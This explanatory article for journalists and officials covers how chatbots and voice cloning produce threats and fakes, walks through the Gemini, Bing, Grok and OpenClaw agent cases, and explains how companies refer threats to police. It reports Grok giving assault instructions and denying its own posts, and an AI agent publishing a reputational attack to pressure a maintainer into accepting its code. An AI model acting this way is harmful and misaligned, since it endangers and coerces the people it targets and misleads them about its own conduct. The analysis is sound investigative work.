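# AI-Generated Threats and Racist Audio in Public Life: How to Judge the Cases and What They Show About Misuse

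## The kinds of case and the questions to ask of each

Journalists, police and election officials now face new kinds of incidents involving chatbots and voice-cloning software. In some, a chatbot wrote a menacing message, or a person used AI to help make a threat or typed a threat into it. In others, a public figure appears to say something racist or misleading in a recording. News coverage tends to label them all "AI", but they involve different technologies and different evidence, and in some of them no person did anything wrong.

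Two cases from late 2026 show how much the cases can differ. On December 3, VeniceIntel, a social media page about local crime, posted a 23-second clip of what sounded like the voice of Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles. MyNewsLA's *Bass Blasts `AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026) reports that Bass said the next day that the clip was a fake that used her voice to make harmful remarks about immigrants. Two months earlier, deputies in Florida arrested a woman at home after Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, alerted the police to a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office (Constantin, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, 2026). If the Los Angeles clip is fake, somebody used software to produce the voice, whereas the woman in Florida allegedly typed her own threat into a chatbot.

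### How a chatbot produces text

A chatbot writes its replies with a language model, a system that developers have trained to continue text. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates the training with "Mary had a little lamb". The model takes the first word, "Mary", and computes how likely each possible next word is. The training software compares that estimate with the actual next word, "had", and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to make "had" more probable. The process repeats with "Mary had", and continues through enormous quantities of text from books, Wikipedia and internet forums. To answer a user, the trained model calculates which words are likely to follow the user's text, adds one of them, and repeats with the longer text until the reply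 is complete.

A language model picks each word partly at random, because always choosing the most probable one makes for repetitive prose. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned" and can plausibly end in "right", "around" or "back". The same question can therefore get different answers. If a reporter checks a screenshot of a menacing reply by typing in the same question and gets a harmless answer, that has not shown the screenshot is fake.

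The kind of case also affects how the words should be interpreted. A threatening letter is evidence of somebody's intention, while a threatening sentence from a chatbot primarily reflects the text the model learned from, the conversation so far and some chance.

### Why chatbots refuse some requests

A model that has had only this first round of training is a poor assistant. CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* notes that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, might continue the question "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", because such questions often appear in exams. More seriously, such a model reproduces what is on the internet, including racism. Pre-release versions of GPT-4 would give advice on buying unlicensed guns and laundering money.

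Developers therefore train the model a second time. In the best-known method, human raters compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one, following the developer's written instructions. Those instructions can tell raters to favour replies that decline a harmful request well. A separate model learns from the raters' choices to score replies, and the developer adjusts the language model towards replies that score highly. Some companies, including Anthropic, let an AI model do part of the rating. This training produces refusals, in which the model declines a harmful request.

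AI products often have safeguards besides the model's trained refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it. A product such as ChatGPT combines models with a chat window and other components, which may include a filter that blocks harmful text on its way in or out. When a chatbot produces something vile, the model's training, the filter or both may have failed.

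Companies set the rules for what their models may say. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, prohibits any use of its models to facilitate acts of violence. The company is more permissive about insults. It explained in a March 2026 post that a model should put safety first when a user wants help making a bomb, but should generally go along with a user who asks to be "roasted", or mocked for fun. A reader who sees only a screenshot of a cruel sentence therefore can't tell whether the model malfunctioned or the user asked for a joke.

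Talk of violence is even harder to sort. People bring it up in fiction, in discussions of history or politics, or out of fear. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to distinguish such talk from a conversation that is moving towards a threat. A system that has to make this distinction will sometimes mistake harmless talk for a threat and sometimes miss a real one.

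None of this training is guaranteed to work. CSET wrote, in an explainer from the time of GPT-4, that developers use these techniques because they seem to work, and that the techniques make a model unlikely to show its harmful abilities but don't remove them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, harmful output has become harder to get, but users still sometimes get it.

### How voice cloning works

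Faked voices come from a different kind of system. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) distinguish three techniques in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*. Text-to-speech software reads a script aloud. Voice conversion changes a recording of one person so that it sounds like someone else saying the same words. Voice cloning uses a sample of a particular person's voice to produce audio of that person apparently speaking a script.

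*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google design that still shows the steps in cloning a voice clearly. It joins three separately trained parts. The first, a speaker encoder, turns a few seconds of someone's speech into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. The researchers trained it on recordings of thousands of people to check whether a voice belongs to a given speaker, so the numbers describe what sets one voice apart from others. The second part uses the script and the embedding to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how strong the sound should be at each pitch from moment to moment. The third, a vocoder, turns the spectrogram into a sound wave.

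A cloned voice can read a script even if the real speaker has never said any of the words in it. The Google system could also imitate speakers who were absent from its training data. Officials and candidates are easy to sample because hours of their clear speech are public.

Cloning is also cheap, and the results can fool many listeners. In late 2024, *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the price of 30 minutes of audio in a chosen person's voice at under $10. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment with a commercial cloning product in which people thought the clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. Participants correctly identified whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the embedding captures rhythm and emotion less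 well than the general sound of a voice, and a short or noisy sample gives a worse copy.

Some newer voice-cloning systems, such as VALL-E, cut speech into small coded units and learn to continue a sequence of them, much as the language model behind a chatbot continues a sequence of words. But these systems still speak a script that somebody supplies.

### Four kinds of case

In the first kind of case, a chatbot writes something menacing that its user did not ask for, as when Google's Gemini produced a message in 2024 urging a student to die. There may be no culprit. The useful evidence is the complete conversation, and the questions are about how the developer trained the model and filtered its output.

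In another kind of case, someone uses a chatbot or a voice clone to produce some of the material for a threat. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbid customers to use the company's services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation", a rule that applies to users in addition to the model's training. The most important consideration in judging such a case is added capability, meaning what AI let this person do that they could not have done without it. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish a threatening letter has gained very little, since people can write threatening letters without help.

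A person may also type a threat into a chatbot, as the woman in Florida allegedly did. According to the arrest report, as summarised in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Claude's automated safety systems flagged the messages, a human reviewed them, and law enforcement became involved. Anthropic had not confirmed the case when the article appeared. Cases like this provide evidence about how companies monitor conversations, but almost none about what language models help people do, because the threat would have been the same if written in a paper diary.

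The remaining kind is the faked voice. The best-known examples are the racist recording that faked the voice of a school principal in Pikesville, Maryland, and the robocall that imitated President Joe Biden before New Hampshire's 2024 primary. Los Angeles had two such disputes in the autumn of 2026. *Fake AI voice posing as Nithya Raman draws ethics complaints* (Seedorff, 2026) reports that, before the Bass clip, the campaign of mayoral candidate Nithya Raman filed ethics complaints against a super PAC over an AI-generated voice that impersonated her. A super PAC is a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums so long as it does not coordinate with a candidate.

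Faked voices are mostly not evidence about chatbots, though people who write about "AI misuse" often treat them that way. The deception depends on a voice model. A language model at most wrote the script, and the script for a 23-second clip is a few sentences that anyone could write in a minute. A chatbot that refused every hateful request would not have stopped someone who wrote the words by hand, so the safeguards that could have mattered are those of the voice-cloning service.

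Some recordings described as AI-generated may involve no AI. CSIS noted in 2024 that people who spread false stories still do well with older methods, such as editing a genuine recording misleadingly or presenting it out of context, and that this had limited their need for synthetic media. A recording called fake may also be genuine. Bass has only denied making the remarks, and an official who had made them might do the same, so the clip remains an alleged fake until someone has tested it.

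Cases also overlap. A threatening voicemail in a cloned voice is both a threat and an impersonation. It helps to start with what the AI produced. If the user wrote the menacing words and nothing the AI produced reached a victim, the case is a threat typed to a chatbot. If the chatbot wrote menacing words, the next question is whether the user asked for them. If the AI produced a sound recording, most of what is known about chatbots and their refusals does not apply.

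### Three meanings of "reporting"

The word "report" causes a good deal of confusion here because it can mean news coverage, an AI company's referral of a user's messages to the police, or an entry in an incident database. An incident database is a public collection of reported harms involving AI, compiled mostly from news stories. In the Florida case, "report" could mean either Anthropic's referral of a user or the later news coverage of Anthropic.

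A claim that "reports of AI threats have doubled" could therefore mean more articles, more referrals or more database entries, and each of these can rise while the number of threats stays the same. Editors may become more interested in the subject, a company may start referring milder messages, or compilers may catch up on old stories. The three also do not confirm one another, because a database entry based on a news story adds no new evidence, and the story may itself rest on one party's word. Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026) names the mayor's own office as its source. It is clearer to call Raman's filing a complaint to a regulator.

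### Base rates

A base rate is how common something is in the whole population, before anyone applies a test or notices a warning sign. When a working smoke alarm goes off in a kitchen, the cause is usually burnt toast, because toast burns often and houses very rarely catch fire. Someone who knew how good the alarm was but not how rare fires are would call the fire brigade far too often.

The same reasoning applies to a flagged message, a suspicious recording, and the impression that news stories leave. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If something happened to just one user in ten million over a year, there would be about a hundred cases, enough for two news stories a week. A documented case proves that something can happen, but not how often it does. The report found well-documented incidents of scams, fraud, blackmail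 and similar uses of AI-generated content, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

### The questions, in order

The order of the questions matters in a new case, because a threat may need a response before the facts are complete, and the legal answer depends on nearly all the earlier answers.

1. What kind of case is it? The label "AI" does not settle this.
2. Whom should one tell? A possible threat to life can call for the police before anyone knows who wrote it or how.
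3. Is the recording real, edited or synthetic? Establishing this is authentication.
4. Who made or spread it, and with which tool? This is attribution, and it can fail even when everyone agrees that a recording is fake.
5. What effect did it have? Many people may hear a clip without one of them changing a vote.
6. Which law applies? The answer differs between a threat, a deceptive phone call and an insult to someone's reputation.
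7. What stood in the way? Refusals, filters and identity checks belong to different companies, and some held where others did not.
8. How common are such cases? This is a question about base rates, and no single case can answer it.

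## Reading a reported threat: a chatbot's own words or a person's use of AI

When an AI produces menacing words or pictures, how to classify the case depends mostly on what people asked it for. News stories often leave out the request because headlines usually feature the menacing sentence instead.

### Gemini and the homework questions

In November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the problems of older adults, with his sister sitting next to him. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Gemini produced a paragraph that called its reader "a waste of time and resources" and ended "Please die. Please." Reddy told CBS News that the message scared him for more than a day.

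Most messages like this reach reporters as screenshots. In this case, Reddy's sister also posted a link to the conversation on Google's own site, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The AI Incident Database's *Google's Gemini Allegedly Generates Threatening Response in Routine Query* lists the link. This was better evidence because anyone could read what came before the reply, and a page on Google's servers is much harder to fake than a screenshot.

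The conversation before the reply was schoolwork, about 20 prompts by Morales's count in *Gemini AI tells the user to die*. The user mostly pasted in assignment questions, some of them about the abuse of older people, and sometimes asked Gemini to add to an answer. The final message contained two true-or-false questions, one about the nearly 10 million American children who live in a household headed by a grandparent and the other about whether people's social networks grow as they age. It also included stray text from the quiz page, such as "TrueFalse" and "Listen". The user did not ask for an insult, a story or a role-play anywhere in the visible conversation.

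Google's statements explained little. The company told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this one broke its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. But the message is fluent and clearly addressed to a reader, so "non-sensical" fits only its lack of connection to the homework. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* reports that Google posted on X that the reply was an isolated incident specific to one conversation, and that it was working to stop people from sharing or continuing that conversation. Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot tells user to 'please die'* reports that Google had found no systemic problem but could not rule out a malicious attempt to elicit the reply.

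Other people got further hostile text from Gemini. PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm* describes X users who continued the shared conversation from where Reddy had stopped. When one of them objected to dying, Gemini drafted a reply saying that the user's death would be best for everyone. It eventually offered details of crisis services instead. The results varied with the account, the timing and small differences in formatting.

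This was a weak reproduction because the conversation already contained the hostile message. A language model continues the text it receives, so further hostility was to be expected. A proper test would start from the pasted quiz questions, before the hostile message, and generate the next reply many times. Still, strangers using their own accounts got similar text from Gemini, which counts against the suspicion that Reddy had doctored the page. This also suggests that something about the conversation made hostile text fairly likely, rather than a one-in-a-billion accident.

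What prompted the reply remains unclear. In *why is gemini telling the user to die*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor noted that some of the homework questions were about abuse and thought Gemini was giving an example of verbal abuse. Another thought the conversation resembled a science-fiction plot in which a machine snaps after too many repetitive questions. If so, Gemini continued the plot, and its safety training did not suppress the pattern. Niusha Shafiabady, a researcher at the Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the reply picked up the negative theme of the conversation. Some Reddit users suspected a trick, and a few commenters took the stray "Listen" as a sign that the user had given Gemini spoken instructions that the transcript left out. The word may instead have been the label of an audio button on the quiz page, copied along with the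 text. Reddy said he had done nothing to provoke the reply.

Some of these ideas can be tested, mostly by Google. The company should have records of what its model received, so it was in the best position to determine whether there were hidden instructions, but it left the question open. To test the idea about verbal abuse, Google could delete the questions on abuse from the conversation, rerun the rest several thousand times and see whether hostile replies became rarer. The science-fiction idea is harder to check because it depends on what the model learned in training. Outsiders can no longer do much to test either idea without the version of Gemini that was running that week. Shafiabady also remarks that such software is a black box nobody can fully predict, which is fair, but no test could contradict it.

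Google states that Gemini has filters against violent and disrespectful content. Whatever caused the model to generate this paragraph, those filters also failed to block it.

### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft had run into a similar problem in February 2023, when it gave some users early access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Newman's *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI* quotes one reply to a user: "You have tried to deceive me, confuse me, and annoy me." The reply is hostile, but it isn't a threat. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote that a conversation with the chatbot had unsettled him so deeply that he couldn't sleep afterwards.

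Many of these users were testing the chatbot, like the people Newman describes who "pushed the bot" to see what it would do. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that trouble tended to arise in sessions of 15 or more questions. It gave two reasons, reported in Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*: a very long chat can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model sometimes reflects the user's tone. Both are plausible for a system that continues text, because after twenty angry exchanges the text it is continuing is a quarrel.

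Microsoft had therefore described a pattern that other people could look for, even if nobody could reproduce a particular reply word for word. It then limited conversations to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, according to OnMSFT's *Major quality improvement coming to the new Bing this week* (2023). A later update set the limit at six exchanges per conversation and let users choose between a precise, a balanced and a creative tone. Such a cap keeps users from reaching the point where things go wrong, but it doesn't change the model's tendencies. It is also a poor test of Microsoft's explanation, because it prevents anything that would happen late in a conversation, whatever the cause.

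Reddy's conversation was longer than 15 questions, so length may also have played some part in Gemini's reply. However, the quiz questions had no hostile tone for Gemini to reflect. One conversation with another company's model, almost two years later, can't settle the matter.

### Grok and the people who asked

People had asked for Grok's posts about Will Stancil in July 2025, unlike Gemini's message, though the two cases may look similar in a headline. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. Stancil is a Minnesota lawyer and former legislative candidate who often argues with racist accounts there. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that on July 8 a user asked Grok for instructions for breaking into Stancil's house and then for assaulting him. Grok supplied them and estimated when Stancil would be asleep from the times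 of his posts. Other users joined in. Stancil told a Minnesota Star Tribune columnist that he had counted hundreds of violent posts by the end of the day (*Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok*, 2025).

Grok used to refuse such requests. When Stancil asked it what had changed in the last two days, Grok answered that Musk's "recent tweaks" had loosened its filters. An answer like that is not reliable evidence for a reporter, even if it turns out to be roughly right, because a chatbot generates statements about itself in the same way as any other text. Grok also denied having written things it had just posted.

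xAI's own explanation was more useful, because its staff had run experiments. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update accidentally added some outdated instructions to those that Grok followed when it answered posts. They stayed in place for 16 hours. xAI's engineers then tried the system with different parts of the instructions removed, a method known as ablation, and blamed three lines. These told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging. As a result, xAI said, Grok gave more weight to matching the earlier posts in a thread than to refusing an unsavoury request. Microsoft had said much the same about Bing and its users' tone.

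But Saeedy found that on July 6 xAI had also added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted this line on the night of July 8, though it is not one of the three lines the company blamed. Because xAI changed several things within three days, outsiders can't tell from the timing alone which change mattered, and they have only the company's summary of its experiments.

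Few chatbot outputs have been reproduced so publicly. Hundreds of people made similar requests on the same day, and Grok complied repeatedly until xAI paused its chatbot's replies that evening. The company later said it had removed the outdated code and restructured the system, and it published Grok's new instructions. xAI was slower to remove the posts. Lubin, in *Grok’s latest disturbing messages*, noted that the replies about Stancil's home were still online the next morning. xAI eventually deleted the worst posts, but by then Stancil had taken screenshots.

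Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Stancil also thought the prompts were the important part. "Who cares, [Grok is] a robot," he told the Star Tribune, but he found the people asking the questions unnerving. He had reason to be worried, since a few weeks earlier a gunman had killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband in their home.

An investigator who classifies the Grok posts as a malfunction will overlook the users who prompted them. *Grok 3 Reportedly Generated Graphic Threats and Hate Speech*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, shows how easily this happens. Its description mentions the users' prompts, but its automatic classification lists the cause of the harm as "AI" and the intent as "Unintentional", the same as in the entry for Gemini. That may be fair to xAI, which presumably did not intend the posts, but it leaves out the users who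 deliberately asked for a description of Stancil's murder.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In the case of Scott Shambaugh, a person was involved, but it was much harder to establish what that person had asked for. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, and helps decide which code changes to accept. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change. The account was operated by an AI agent, a program in which a language model takes actions such as editing code or publishing web pages, instead of only answering in a chat window. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to vouch for each contribution, and Shambaugh closed the proposal.

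The agent then published a blog post about Shambaugh. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he writes that the agent searched his past contributions and personal information, mixed what it found with invented details, and accused him of prejudice and of protecting "his little fiefdom". The agent linked to the post under the rejected code with the words "Judge the code, not the coder", as quoted by the programmer and AI blogger Willison (2026). It later published an apology.

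This was an attack on Shambaugh's reputation, and the passages he quotes contain no threat of violence or anything else. He saw it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, and he worried that other agents would turn to blackmail. Headlines about an AI "threatening" a developer would have confused what happened with what he feared might happen next.

Some days later the agent's operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published the operator's statement in a follow-up, which the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog often about its work and deal with responses by itself. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared.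 One clause of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", which contradicts the rest and is probably missing a "not".

The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when right, always to support free speech and not to be an "asshole". It contained no instruction to attack anyone and, as Shambaugh noted, no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

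It is unclear whether the agent acted alone. In an earlier post, also reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh used public records of the account to show that it had worked for 59 hours at regular intervals, day and night, and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that a program was running the account, but much weaker evidence that nobody had told the program to attack him, because a person can type one instruction and leave an agent to run for days. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was only pretending to be an AI. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target. Willison thought that an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but noted that prompting one to do it would also be trivial. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With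 AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* was more sceptical about such agents in general, citing Moltbook, a social network for them where much of the supposedly independent activity had clearly come from humans.

The events would be difficult to rerun because the operator had switched between models from several companies and the agent could rewrite its own personality file. The mix of models also meant that no single company could investigate the case and announce a fix, as xAI had. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account became inactive. By then the operator had let it run for six days after the attack.

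Ars Technica, a technology news site, had to retract a story about the affair because it included quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Reporters covering a case like this should copy every quotation from the original page by hand.

### Whether a threat needs someone who means it

People who accept every fact about the Gemini message can still disagree about whether it was a threat. On one view it wasn't, because a threat tells someone that the speaker means to harm them, and Gemini had no such plan and no means of carrying one out. The wording supports this view more than the headlines do. The message insults its reader and urges him to die, but it contains no statement that anyone will harm him. If a classmate had sent it, it would have been vicious abuse, and perhaps encouragement to suicide, but hardly a threat to attack him.

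The other view focuses on the message's effect on the reader. Reddy was frightened even though he was with his sister. The siblings told CBS News that the same words could lead someone who was alone and thinking about self-harm to act on those thoughts. Reddy also said that a person who threatened someone might face consequences, and asked who was liable in this case. On this view, a message can do the same harm as a threat even if nobody meant it, and the company that supplied the message should be held responsible.

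Both views seem right, but for different purposes. A police officer mostly needs to know whether somebody might act, and Gemini's message gives no reason to think so. Similarly, Shambaugh already knew that an AI agent had written the angry 1,100-word attack on him, so he didn't take it as the work of an obsessive person who might want to hurt him physically. Without that knowledge, he might reasonably have been afraid. A developer or regulator, however, needs to know how Gemini's message could affect a reader, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that nobody meant it.

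A news story can fairly call what Gemini produced a "threatening message," but "threat" is better kept for cases in which a person wants the target to be afraid or hurt. The posts about Stancil are probably threats by this definition, even though software wrote every word, because users asked for them in public where he would see them. Some of those users may only have wanted to shock. US law has a separate test for whether such a post is a "true threat."

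### Threats that people make with AI

*AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025), a New York Times report that appears in The Star, opens with the case of Caitlin Roper, who works for the Australian activist group Collective Shout. In 2025, while she was campaigning against video games that glorify rape and sexual torture, harassers sent her hundreds of abusive posts, and AI-generated pictures showed her dead. In some of the videos, she was wearing a blue floral dress that she owns and had worn in a photo published by an Australian newspaper a few years before.

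AI added realism and personal detail to the threats, as the dress shows. Harassers could always write that a woman should die, and skilled ones could edit her face into a picture, but making such a picture now takes very little skill or source material. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of a company that detects fakes, told the Times that a single profile image is enough, whereas convincing fakes once required many photos, like those available of a film star. Roper said that details like the dress made the abuse feel "more real" and like a different kind of violation.

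It is less clear that AI increased the amount of abuse. The Times describes a surge of abuse against Roper and her colleagues but gives no earlier figure for comparison, and only some of the abuse seemed to involve AI. Campaigners on contentious subjects received a lot of abuse long before image generators existed.

Some of the harassers also claimed they had used Grok to find out where the women lived and which cafes they went to. If that is true, it is more alarming than the pictures, because it would mean somebody was taking steps to find them. But the harassers wanted to frighten the women, so they had an obvious reason to make this up. xAI did not respond to questions from the Times. The harassers' claim to have made the images with Grok is easier to believe, since the Times tried the chatbot and it readily added a bloody gunshot wound to a photo of a real person.

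X removed some of the images and accounts but told Roper that other posts showing her violent death did not break its rules. When she posted examples herself, X temporarily locked her account for gratuitous gore. A victim who wants to keep evidence should therefore store it privately rather than rely on the platform.

A violent AI video may not threaten any particular person. The Times also found a YouTube channel with more than 40 realistic videos, each showing a woman being shot. YouTube took the channel down for breaking its rules. If the women were invented and nobody sent the videos to anyone, the material is disturbing but there is no target to protect. If a video showed a real woman, or if somebody sent a woman a link to it, it could be a threat against her.

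People can also use AI for swatting, which means making a false emergency call to send a large number of police officers to an address. The National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the chief legal officers of the US states, said in 2025 that AI "has significantly intensified the scale, precision and anonymity" of these attacks. The Times reports that callers can now clone voices and manipulate images to make a false report convincing, but it gives no figures on how often this happens.

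In its most detailed example, a serial swatter used simulated gunfire, not a cloned voice, to make it seem that someone was shooting in the parking lot of a high school in Washington state. The school locked down for 20 minutes while police officers and federal agents came to the campus. Gunfire is available in any collection of sound effects, so AI may have added nothing here that an old recording could not. A synthetic voice, by contrast, would let a hoax caller keep their own voice off the recording. It could also let one person make many calls. The voice probably wouldn't need to be very realistic, because police have to respond to a plausible report of a shooting even if the caller sounds a little strange. Brian Asmus, a former police chief who ran security for the school district at the time, thought the technology made false alarms harder to distinguish from real ones, though.

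A related kind of fake makes an innocent person look dangerous. In the spring of 2025, a high school locked down because of a deepfake video that showed one of its students with a gun. In Carmel, New York, in 2023, students faked a principal making racist threats. Such fakes harm both the person who appears to make the threat and the people who believe they are in danger. The apparent speaker intended nothing, while the students who made the Carmel fake may have meant it as a joke or as an attack on the principal. Their scheme would hardly have worked without the realism AI supplied, because a typed page of racist threats signed with the principal's name would have fooled far fewer people than the sight or sound of the principal making them.

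A person may also send a threat that they asked a chatbot to draft. None of the cases above is of this kind, since Grok published its own posts and Roper's harassers used AI mainly for pictures. A journalist covering such a prosecution should check what the court papers mean by a phrase such as "used ChatGPT". The defendant may have asked the chatbot to write the message, used it to look up an address, or typed the threat into it without sending it to anyone.

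If the chatbot did write the message, the most informative document is the prompt. If the sender named the victim and described what would happen to them in the prompt, the chatbot contributed only the phrasing. AI would matter more if the sender barely knew the victim's language, or if one person used it to write hundreds of differently worded messages, which the victim might well think came from many people.

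### What to collect

Much of the evidence in these cases was easy to get on the first day and hard or impossible to get later. Five things are worth saving before anyone writes a headline or opens a case file.

- Get the full transcript or the original file. For a chatbot, this means the whole conversation, preferably through a link on the company's own site, with a saved copy in case the company closes the link. For a picture, video or recording, it means the file that the victim first received, since apps often alter a file when people forward it.
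- Write down the date and time, with the time zone. Grok refused a request on one day and granted it two days later, so a test run the following week may be a test of a different system.
- Identify the tool as exactly as possible, including the version and any settings. "AI" is too vague and sometimes wrong: the maker of a violent video sent to a Florida judge in 2023 probably used a video game.
- Find out who prompted the tool and what they asked for. This includes standing instructions, such as an agent's personality file or the directions that a company gives its chatbot. The chatbot's own explanation does not count.
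- Establish who received the material and how. Reddy read his message in a private chat, Stancil's appeared in front of everyone on X, and Roper's harassers sent theirs to her. If the target has not seen it yet, somebody has to decide whether and how to tell them.

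## Deciding when a threat typed to a chatbot should go to the police

When someone types a threat into a chatbot, the target usually doesn't see it. The company that runs the chatbot may be the only one able to warn anybody, and its staff have to judge from the conversation alone whether the user means it. A relative who sees such a message on someone's phone knows far more about the person and can call the police or a crisis line, and shouldn't wait, assuming the company has noticed.

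### From an automated flag to the police

The procedure OpenAI described in April 2026 begins with software that scans what users write. It uses classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), language models, blocklists and hash-matching (which recognises copies of files already on a list). Hash-matching is useful against known illegal images but can't recognise a newly written threat, which classifiers and language models have to detect instead. People can also report a user to the company, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

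A trained employee then reads the flagged conversation, including the surrounding messages, and considers any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it includes this step because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying what the user intended. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. Staff investigate a small number of cases further, rating the risk against set criteria and consulting mental health and behavioural experts about the difficult ones. If they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

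Most violations end with a ban and involve only OpenAI and the user. A banned user can appeal, and OpenAI can restore the account. A referral to the police is much harder to undo because they already have the messages.

The arrest report in the Florida case is the source of what is known about Anthropic's procedure. Constantin reports that, according to investigators, the company's software checks for key phrases and threatening content, and the woman's messages went to human reviewers because they were so severe. The police were describing a private company's system and may well have simplified it.

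### How the companies word their thresholds

OpenAI's threshold requires a risk to be both imminent, meaning the harm could happen soon, and credible, meaning the user might really cause it. A detailed plan for next year could be credible without being imminent. If someone on another continent angrily threatens to kill a film star tonight, the threat sounds imminent but is hardly credible.

OpenAI has used stricter wording. In 2025 Al-Sibai, a writer for the technology site Futurism, quoted an OpenAI post saying the company "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The 2026 version drops "serious physical" and states that OpenAI notifies the police, not that it "may" do so. It also describes the criteria as flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack in the conversation. However, the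 Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that OpenAI's website still carried something close to the older wording in August 2026. Because the wording differs by page and date, anyone who quotes the threshold should give both.

Anthropic has two relevant texts that are easy to confuse. Its privacy policy, in force since September 10, 2026, lets it share personal data with law enforcement when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The harm need not be imminent. The other text, which covers requests from governments, is stricter. Anthropic requires valid legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant, unless it believes an emergency may result in "imminent physical harm or death".

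This emergency exception applies when a government asks for a user's data. In the Florida case, according to police, Anthropic's reviewers contacted law enforcement themselves. The privacy policy is therefore a better guide to what the company allows itself to do than the exception, which Dellinger (2026) suggested the case had met in Gizmodo's *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*.

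When the disclosure clause appeared in June, an anonymous post, *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), objected that it replaced a warrant with the company's good faith. LessWrong's automatic filter rejected the post under the forum's ban on AI-written work. That is a reason to check the post's facts, but it doesn't refute its arguments. ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of company policies, shows that Anthropic published the new text on June 8, to take effect on July 8. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* already let the company disclose data if it judged this necessary to protect "the health and safety of you or any other person". The new clause also covers serious harm to property.

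### Two arrests in Florida

The Florida woman sent Claude her first message about the Lee County Sheriff's Office at 5:10 a.m. on September 26, 2026, allegedly threatening to attack it right away. At 1:07 the next morning, according to Dellinger, she added that this was the "100% last chance" and that she had got a new gun. Local station WINK News first reported her arrest on September 30. Court records show a charge filed the same day of making written threats, a felony that carries up to 15 years in prison. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for November 2. Sheriff Carmine Marceno told WINK News that she said she used AI like a "diary".

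The referral is easy to defend on the messages alone, because they contained a target, a weapon and a time. A reviewer at Anthropic had no way to check whether the gun existed, but the police could. A reporter would learn more about the danger by finding out whether she owned a gun, and whether she had ever gone near the office or contacted it, than by quoting more of the chat. It also matters that the office she allegedly threatened investigated her, with one of its own intelligence detectives taking over the case. Whether a company should report words typed only to a chatbot is a separate question from whether those words legally count as a threat.

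In another Florida case, the police had evidence from outside the chat. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst at a large investment bank repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. 박 reports that the man recorded her hobbies and the places she went. He described waiting in a gym car park, shooting her if she rejected him, and then killing himself. He said he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun. OpenAI reviewed the conversation and reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to the Florida police.

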